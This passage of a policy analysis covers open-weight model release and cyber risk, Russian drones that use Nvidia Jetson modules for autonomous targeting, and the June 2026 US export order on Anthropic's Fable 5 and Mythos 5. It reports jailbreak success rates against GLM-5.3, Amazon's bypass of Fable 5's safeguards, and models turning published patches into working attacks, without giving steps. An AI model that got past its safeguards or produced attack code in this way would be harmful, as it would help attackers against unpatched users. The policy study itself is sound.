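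The value of those months depends on how fast defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose adversaries get substitutes at a rate of 1.85 per year and the developer plans to publish after six months. If defenders take three months on average to deploy a fix, the chance that a given fix is in place before adversaries get a substitute or the developer publishes is about 65%. If they take six months, it falls to 44%. Faster patching can therefore help as much as a longer delay. (The formula is μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)), where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy fixes, λ is the rate at which adversaries get substitutes, and τ is the planned delay before publication.)

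Even a finished fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### The case for open release

The argument from defence is strong because most organisations that need protection will never be on a developer's list of trusted partners. AISI points out that these organisations can host an open-weight model privately and adapt it to their own systems. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, although Anthropic competes with the company that made it. But the Firefox result suggests that equal access does not bring equal benefit. An attacker needs one unpatched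 machine, while a defender has to find the flaw, write the fix and get it to every user.

Open weights give countries without a leading AI company insurance against being cut off from AI models. The United States showed in June that it could cut off foreign access to American models, but no government can switch off a copy on somebody else's servers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge, though they find this hedge more politically exposed than people assume. Almost any government could afford three servers, so a poor country could run K3 for its cyber defence agency. It could not run the model for its whole population, which would probably still depend on a foreign host.

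Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check a model. AISI and CAISI could run only a limited set of tests on K3 while Moonshot hosted it, but anyone with the weights can repeat their work without permission. Some safety research also needs the weights. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access, but a weaker one for publishing to everybody. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights what a model was trained on, and any problems they find after the release are found too late to prevent it. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving the weights to several independent laboratories before release.

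Withholding one model may push its users towards others that are harder to monitor, as could happen with Boko Haram. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Anthropic's best hacking model irrelevant. This was slightly premature, because the best open-weight model AISI had tested by then was about level with closed models from the previous November to February, and GLM-5.3 arrived only that September.

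The displacement argument is sound where a substitute exists, but it doesn't apply to a model that is more capable than any other. It can also become circular, because each developer who publishes on the grounds that others will do so anyway gives the next developer the same reason to publish.

### The case for restriction

Open release is irreversible, so a developer has a good reason to wait when nobody is sure what a model can do. That reason weakens if another developer will publish an equivalent model within six months, because the capability will then be impossible to withdraw whatever the first developer does.

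The second argument concerns safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove. Recent Chinese models have had weak safeguards to begin with. AISI's experience with K3.1 Pro is one example. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that never worked on protected Claude models.

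Anthropic had an interest in that result, and GAO's more patient investigators got an attack plan from Claude. Still, all three sets of tests show a difference in the same direction. The good results of Falcon3, an open-weight model, suggest that some of this difference comes from developers' choices rather than from openness itself.

Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training data is harder to undo than ordinary safeguards, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing skill rather than just remove its refusals. It is probably the most promising measure for open-weight models. By Moonshot's own figures, though, it had a small effect, and a well-funded group could reverse it with further training.

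If leading developers agreed to withhold their most dangerous models, violations would be unusually easy to detect, since nobody can publish weights secretly. The agreement would be weak on participation and enforcement, because one developer outside it could end its effect for everyone and no penalty would reverse the release of weights.

Real attacks test these arguments better than benchmarks do, but they are hard to interpret. In October, a series of critical software flaws came to light, which people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. People can repair a flaw that researchers disclose, and the number of disclosures does not show whether attackers or defenders benefited more, or whether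 the models involved were open.

The marginal risk of each release is easier to estimate. K3 was somewhat better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which people could already download, so its release added a moderate amount of risk. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by much more, but if Moonshot's test is right, it added little to what DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already offered. By the same reasoning, a closed developer that published a model six months ahead of all of these would add far more risk than Moonshot did, and lone attackers and petty criminals would gain the most from it.

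## Drones that steer themselves, built from commercial parts

Kimi K3 needs about three servers to run, but the AI on an attack drone can run on a single module smaller than a bank card. Several types of Russian attack drone use the Jetson Orin, which the American chip designer Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars for use in robots, factory automation and teaching.

A cheap drone normally depends on two radio signals. It uses signals from navigation satellites, such as GPS, to work out its position, and a link to the operator carries video and commands. A jammer can block both, so autonomy for such a drone mostly means being able to keep operating without them.

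### Flying without a signal

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the drone is 800 metres off after 40 kilometres. A camera can correct this. Software compares the ground below with stored photographs, finds the best match and works out the drone's position. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, presumably uses this method to help it navigate. The method works less well at night, or if snow has fallen since the photographs were taken.

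Losing the operator's link matters most in the last few hundred metres of the flight, because defenders tend to put jammers next to whatever they are protecting. On the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood, the operator marks a target on the video and software follows it from one camera frame to the next, so the attack continues if the link fails. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, this software follows contrast and movement without recognising the object, so it would follow a tractor as readily as a tank. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre, but the cable adds weight and shortens their range.

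The early Molniya reportedly cost around $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. CSIS cites reports of roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 launches and 400 Lancet launches in September 2025. Even at $5,000 each, those Molniyas would have cost $11 million, against $20 million for the Lancets. These figures count launches rather than hits, so they do not show which drone does more damage for the money.

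### Following a target and choosing one

A Molniya that follows what its operator has marked is carrying out a person's decision. A weapon that selects its own targets gets only a route or an area, and its software determines what to attack there. Both need a camera and a small computer, so it can be hard to tell them apart from the outside. (Whether the law should treat them differently is a main subject of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.)

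Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a free neural network that draws a box around each object in a picture and gives it a label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. CSIS also says that the V2U does not classify objects by their meaning, which is odd because YOLOv5 labels objects.

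The best evidence that the V2U can operate alone is that those Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them. CSIS's most dramatic example, from May 2025, is weaker evidence. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. CSIS attributes this to a decision by the drones' software, but V2Us recovered in June and July still had mobile-phone modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

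On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts think no operator was in control, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drone was one of about six Molniyas, none of which was transmitting. Wreckage from such drones contained cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for contacting an operator. The modules were unencrypted, so the experts could view their terrain images and the code showing which kinds of targets they were trained to recognise.

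A person had chosen the petrol station, although Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous. The software had to pick out an object there, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a target. The attack is therefore good evidence that Russia uses weapons that pick their final target unsupervised, but not that the software selected these three people.

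Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials. According to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), the reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that those were Jetson Orins. Fact-checkers at Snopes found no credible evidence that the story was false, but withheld a rating because Russian forces had not confirmed it. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets.

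### What the wreckage shows

Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In November 2026 it had 6,377 component records, nine of which named Nvidia as the manufacturer. Jackson points out that these figures count records, not weapons, so they are little help in estimating how many drones carry a Jetson.

A module in the wreckage does not prove that the weapon used AI. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin in Russia's new Monochrome cruise missile and said only that this "may indicate" AI. A year earlier, the agency had found a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed-136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia builds as the Geran-2 (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). The camera makes machine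 vision more likely, but the parts alone do not show whether the drone follows targets or chooses them.

Experts disagree about how much the Lancet steers itself. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a Jetson module that lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously. Ukrainian specialists who spoke to CSIS watched footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone and thought a person had flown the Lancet to the end. But a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature that takes over in the final approach. All three accounts could be right if operators use the feature only sometimes.

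CSIS also looked at where 705 components relevant to AI came from. Companies based in the United States had made 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies had made less than 9% of the total. Militarnyi, by contrast, found that most of the V2U's components were Chinese. The two findings are compatible because CSIS did not count motors and batteries. It counted every processor that could in theory run AI, although many probably never did.

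### How the modules reach Russia

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes that the Jetson model in the Monochrome missile came out a year later. It therefore cannot have come from old Russian stock.

The route from commercial supplier to drone is clearest for Russia's V2U strike drone. Ukrainian investigators found that it contains a minicomputer that Leetop, a Chinese company, builds with an Nvidia module. Ukrainian intelligence also named one Russian and two Chinese firms as key suppliers of V2U components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. But few people have tried to trace an individual module in public, so the steps between Leetop and the drone factory are mostly inferred from trade records.

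Those records show a large trade. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Russian companies had bought more than $108 million of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion began. Faisal (2026) says in *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* that the goods passed through more than 300 intermediaries in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. The total covers all Nvidia products, and Jetsons may be a small part of it.

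Jetsons do appear in older customs data. Hong Kong firms shipped an earlier model, the TX2, to Russian buyers in late 2023, according to Silicon UK's *US Cracks Down On Tech Shipments To Russia*. Ukraine has recovered a TX2 from a reconnaissance drone made by ZALA Aero, a company under Western sanctions. That TX2 may not have come from these shipments, since Ukraine had already found this kind of hardware on the battlefield.

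Some sellers help to hide the trade. Nordsint, an investigative group, found drone antennas labelled for use on combine harvesters. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) reports that when the group posed as a supplier to Russian drone makers, a representative of the antennas' Chinese manufacturer offered to sell under another company's name. In another undercover operation, Nordsint told Chinese manufacturers that its order, which included AI targeting modules, was for military use. Nordsint's *Gone Fishing* (2026) explains that customs databases usually list the freight company and not the manufacturer, so the manufacturer can plausibly deny involvement.

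Nvidia said of the missile that "Pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels". According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Nvidia had said in 2025 that it would cut off distributors that broke export rules. Nvidia cannot track every used module, but resale explains a part from an old robot better than it explains the V2U's computer, which is another manufacturer's product. Nvidia could at least ask such manufacturers where they sell.

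### What armed groups fly

Tran's *Leveling the Battlefield* cites 440 documented cases of non-state actors using weaponised drones between 2016 and 2020, or about 88 a year. A case may involve several drones, but the total is still very small compared with 2,200 launches of one Russian model in a month.

Most of these groups rely on a pilot or on satellite navigation. In Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State's pilots watched live video from hobby quadcopters and dropped grenades from them. Boko Haram's factions, one of them an Islamic State affiliate, have also begun to use armed drones, but the evidence that they use AI concerns chatbots. Drug cartels in Mexico and elsewhere can buy a $5,000 drone that carries about 35 pounds (16 kilograms) across a border. Tran calls such drones AI-enabled and warns that they could one day identify and attack border agents, but gives no example of one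 that has recognised a target.

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, are more capable and have Iranian support. In 2022 they attacked fuel tankers and an airport in the United Arab Emirates. Their long-range drones can fly automatically to coordinates entered before launch, which requires no machine vision because targets such as airports are fixed. The nearest thing to evidence of home-made guidance software in Yemen comes from the rocket cell that Anthropic banned from using Claude.

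Some armed groups may be using drones with machine vision without anyone having noticed. Ukraine has specialists who take apart almost every drone that comes down, while Yemen and north-east Nigeria have far fewer. Even good footage left experts unsure whether Russia's Lancet drone had machine vision. But armed groups have less need for it, at least where their opponents have few jammers.

The Molniya's history suggests that mass production and training are bigger obstacles than technical skill. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the drone in garages. The Russian government then paid for mass production, and front-line units reported what worked. A volunteer network called Project Archangel has trained thousands of people in drone warfare, usually in courses of two to three months. A militia might be able to build a similar drone in a garage, but it probably lacks the factories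 and training network to use such drones on a large scale.

The Houthis seem more likely to get machine vision from a state sponsor than to develop it themselves. Iran gave Russia the Shahed design, and CSIS cites reports that Iran used Russian-built Geran-2s against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. If Russia is now sending improved drones back to Iran, Iran could pass some on to the Houthis.

### A supply that has to be renewed

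The software spreads almost as easily as a language model. A small version of YOLOv5, an open-source network, has about 7 million weights, takes up roughly 14 megabytes and can run without a data centre. The language model Kimi K3 has nearly 400,000 times as many weights.

The difference is that an attack drone destroys its computer when it explodes. Someone who downloads a language model can use the same copy for years, but an army that launches 2,200 drones a month needs 2,200 computers a month. If each carried a $300 Jetson, that would cost $660,000. Yle's total works out at about $1.9 million a month for all Nvidia products, so such a fleet would absorb about a third of the trade. (Simple target-following needs less computing power, and many Molniyas probably use a cheaper processor.)

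This gives governments many chances to interrupt the supply, unlike with a model whose weights are already public. It also means controls on parts should hinder a large army more than a small group, since a militia that wants ten modules could buy them second-hand for about $3,000.

### Checking buyers, listing firms and reading serial numbers

Western governments have three main ways to keep such parts out of Russian weapons. They expect exporters to check who will use a product, they put companies on sanctions lists, and they trace recovered parts back through the supply chain. Separate rules cover the much larger chips used in data centres.

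End-user checks are weak because a Jetson has many innocent uses. An order from a drone maker's front company can look the same as one from a robotics laboratory. Some companies also seem not to apply their own rules. In December 2022 the Chinese drone-parts brand Tarot-RC announced that its products must not be used in war or sold to Russia or Ukraine. Kharon's *Russians Imported Millions in Chinese Drone Parts That Use Western Chips* found that its products still flowed steadily to Russia, partly in direct shipments. Meta's ban on military use of Llama was also clear but did not stop such use.

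Most of the products in Yle's investigation were already under US or EU sanctions when they were shipped, so adding more products to the lists would probably achieve little. The larger problem is that not every government takes part in the sanctions. Hong Kong says it will enforce only United Nations sanctions, as ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports, and Russia can veto any proposed against it in the Security Council. Indian firms can legally export many restricted goods to Russia. China bans exports of drone parts for military use, but UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Firm Smuggles Military Drone Components to Russia as Tractor Parts* says that more than 90% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology come through China, up from 80% a year earlier. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, but CSIS also considers China the main channel.

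Investigators can detect commercial parts in drones more easily than they can detect the use of any language model, because an exploded drone leaves pieces. The markings on the module in the Monochrome missile identified its exact model, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. The manufacturer can use a serial number to find out which distributor bought that unit, and the distributor's records may lead to the next buyer. Investigators can't trace the part past the first reseller who kept no records, but its date of manufacture is still useful. Brussels Signal's *Russian drones packed with European tech* (2026) reports that journalists found European parts made as recently as 2025 had been going to Russia for its drones, so the trade had clearly continued through three years of sanctions. But investigators usually get this evidence only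 after the weapon has been used.

Enforcement has trouble keeping up. Most of the 300 or more exporters in Yle's investigation shipped Nvidia products to Russia only once, according to *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026). Blacklisting such a company afterwards does little, because its owner can register another. Governments might do better to focus on the distributors that supply many of these firms, and Nvidia could refuse to sell to distributors that won't record their resales.

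Sanctions still have some effect. Reuters found in 2024 that the flow of restricted chips to Russia seemed to be slowing (The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*). Ukrainian intelligence says Russia cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts. Ukraine has an obvious interest in tighter sanctions, but the wreckage supports the claim. But higher prices alone are unlikely to stop production. If smuggling tripled the price of a $300 module, a $5,000 drone would cost only 12% more.

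Participation is less of a problem when the buyer is an armed group. The Security Council has imposed arms embargoes on the Houthis and Islamic State, and Hong Kong says it enforces UN sanctions vigorously. But a shop that sells ten modules to a stranger is unlikely to know that they are going to a militia.

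## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models

The US government has tried to control the transfer of model weights abroad and, more recently, foreign access to hosted models. Unlike a Jetson module, which has to be physically shipped, weights can be sent across a border as a file, and foreign customers can use a hosted model without receiving its weights.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it was the first rule to place the weights of advanced models under export control. It created a category, 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would need about three months to reach that threshold.

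The rule exempted published weights because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain a model after its release. Oddly, this meant a company might need a licence to send closed weights to one foreign laboratory but not to post its weights for the whole world. The rule would not have stopped the PLA's researchers from downloading Llama.

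It also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced an almost total ban, and all other countries had a limit on how much computing power they could import. Several allies in the middle tier objected.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before the main obligations took effect. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement. No working control on model weights replaced the rule.

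### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown's briefing give the main dates:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases both models.
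- 12 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, gets access to either model. Anthropic disables both for all users.
- 26 June: Lutnick exempts a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models.
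- 1 July: Fable 5 returns worldwide.

Under the order, a "foreign person" included anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even Anthropic employees living in California. The company said it could not reliably check nationality in real time. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

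Sorting users would have been difficult even with more time. Many people reach a model through their employer's software, which sends prompts automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a licence requirement could also apply to those indirect users. The provider may know that a firm in Ohio has an account but not that a Canadian engineer typed the question.

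Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a normal regulation needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a wider rule. Nobody had previously used one to cut off every foreigner in the world.

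### What worried the government

Amazon's security researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter followed about a day later (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models.

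David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The letter itself cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

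Anthropic complained in its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the threat. The company argued that the bypass was narrow, that no developer could yet make a model impossible to trick, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that Congress has written into law.

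Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability, because anyone could already download Kimi.

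The tests come from the company with the most to gain from them, and the government never published its own evidence. Anthropic also mentioned only flaws at first, and added the attack code to its account more than two weeks later. But over a hundred security specialists signed an open letter taking broadly the same view, and outsiders can easily test the claim because most of the models are on public sale.

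Hoefer identifies a disagreement that better evidence would not settle, over whether a government should restrict a model only when it adds to what an enemy could already do or whenever it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first, narrower approach. The broader approach is easier to administer because officials do not have to know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

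Many people also suspected that a grudge motivated the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But Anthropic was not the only target, because two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, although that was a request rather than an order.

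### Is answering a prompt an export?

US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers model weights the clearest fit for these rules. If Anthropic had sent a model's weights to a laboratory in Paris, it would plainly have exported something. Lutnick's letter instead covered the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that they were needed to make or use.

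When a customer in Paris sends a prompt, the weights stay on the server and only an answer comes back. BIS had long treated such remote use as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it held that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider does not hand over the code or the underlying technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

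When a foreigner uses the model inside the United States, nothing crosses a border, so the government needed the "deemed exports" rule. Under this rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule therefore applies only if an answer from Fable 5 "releases" Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

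The government's best reply is probably that distillation can eventually transfer, through answers alone, some of what a file would transfer at once. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer a release if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one.

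The comparison is useful but imperfect. Chinese companies have distilled Claude by copying millions of its answers. That is an argument for controlling customers who buy answers in bulk, but it does not explain why a Canadian with one question about a spreadsheet needs a licence.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model itself. Working attack code might be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool, and the customer undoubtedly receives it. This theory avoids the problem with "release", but most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking. A ban on all of them makes sense only as a precaution, if the safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could be.

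The letter also rested on two awkward legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation aimed at military intelligence services in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepted that there were factual grounds for concern about those services, but found no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners. The government could reply that spies rarely reveal their nationality when they sign up. GTG-1002 had used Claude despite Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, so a rule limited to China would have been easy to evade.

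Congress seems to have doubted that the law went this far. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. Critics of the June order infer from the bill that BIS did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about existing law.

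On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a decision this large. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so no court ruled on the question. The government's position looks weak for ordinary users but much stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights directly, some of whom are among the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

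### Did it stop Chinese and Russian intelligence?

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and Russia, so those countries' intelligence services could use Claude only by hiding who they were. A spy with a convincing American identity would also have passed a nationality check. If Anthropic had managed to sort its users by nationality in ninety minutes, the order would have cut off honest foreigners but not such a spy. The order cut off the impostors only because Anthropic switched off the models for everyone.

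Even then, the impostors lost little. They could still use Opus 4.8 through the same false accounts, switch to GPT-5.5, or run Chinese models on their own machines. They would have needed a much broader bypass than Amazon's to get Mythos-level hacking skills out of Fable 5, and Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards.

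The order would have mattered more if a Chinese group really had access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Closing the compromised account would then have been a more natural remedy than the order, but officials may not have known which account it was.

A longer ban would also have delayed a hostile state's access to Mythos 5's level of hacking ability by at most 145 days, even if the state had no other way to get the model or an equivalent before then. Commey's delay model requires an estimate of when a substitute will arrive, but in this case the date is known. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at hacking, came out 145 days after Lutnick's letter.

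### What allies lost

British, French, Japanese and Canadian users lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before launch. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work were interrupted mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The podcast ChinaTalk complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let the chips behind such models reach China (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*).

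IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, written from a European point of view, is more forgiving. It argues that the order was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too, and that it probably reached foreigners only because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That is probably right about the motive, but when access began to return on 26 June, American organisations got it first. At the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, and Lutnick's final letter limited that model to approved US organisations. A hospital network or power company in an allied country that hoped to use the model for defence was therefore worse off than an American one.

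Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS.

Copying that response would be harder with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and most of the necessary computing power is in the United States and China. If costs multiplied by 2.5 each year, a programme that costs $1 billion this year would cost nearly $16 billion three years later to keep its place. Most allies cannot do this alone. Their realistic choices are to negotiate guarantees with Washington, pool resources with neighbours, or run a model whose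 weights somebody else has published.

### The pull of Chinese models

The most capable models with published weights are Chinese. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order served as advertising for them. The day after the order, Z.AI (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders. The following day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana offered its own model "without the risk of export controls".

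The timing is weaker evidence than Graylin and Rosenwasser think, though they insist that none of this was a coincidence. Z.AI must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before Lutnick wrote his letter, because a leading model takes too long to train. The order can explain the marketing and perhaps the release date. They also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and had since risen to about 61% of usage among its top models. They published that figure on 1 July, when Fable 5 had been offline for less than three weeks, so most of the rise must have had other causes, such as price.

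The argument from trust is better than the argument from numbers. A company choosing a supplier for the next five years has to consider possible interruptions, and the June order gave it a concrete example. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the damage will be hard to undo because Washington now has to persuade customers that it is reliable. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to protect themselves with open-weight models.

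Chinese models only partly solve this problem. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the weights of future models. Users would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind within months.

Supporters of early action mainly reply that a block can gain time. Hoefer, who does not take a side, thinks critics underrate this point, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may find that the capability has already spread and cannot be taken back. By contrast, if officials shut down a hosted model by mistake, the company can easily turn it back on after losing a few weeks of business and some trust.

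Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about bypasses. It could probably have trained the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, although Sacks's account suggests that the company would have been in less of a hurry.

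But the order also undermined its own purpose by hindering defenders. From 12 to 26 June, the vetted organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it. They could still use older models, presumably including the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to defenders in April. A short pause on Fable 5 was defensible as a precaution, because people outside Amazon knew so little on the first day. Denying Mythos 5 for two weeks to the people protecting American infrastructure is much harder to defend, unless the rumour about the Chinese group was true.

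### Review before release

The United States now has a standing process for reviewing new models, but most of its rules are secret. It began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* sets out how it should work:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
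2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House finished the detailed framework in early August and that the companies it had invited to a meeting agreed to it. The White House did not publish the framework. Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to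 allied testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is some evidence of how voluntary the process is. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a wide release. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models early. A White House official denied that it approves releases.

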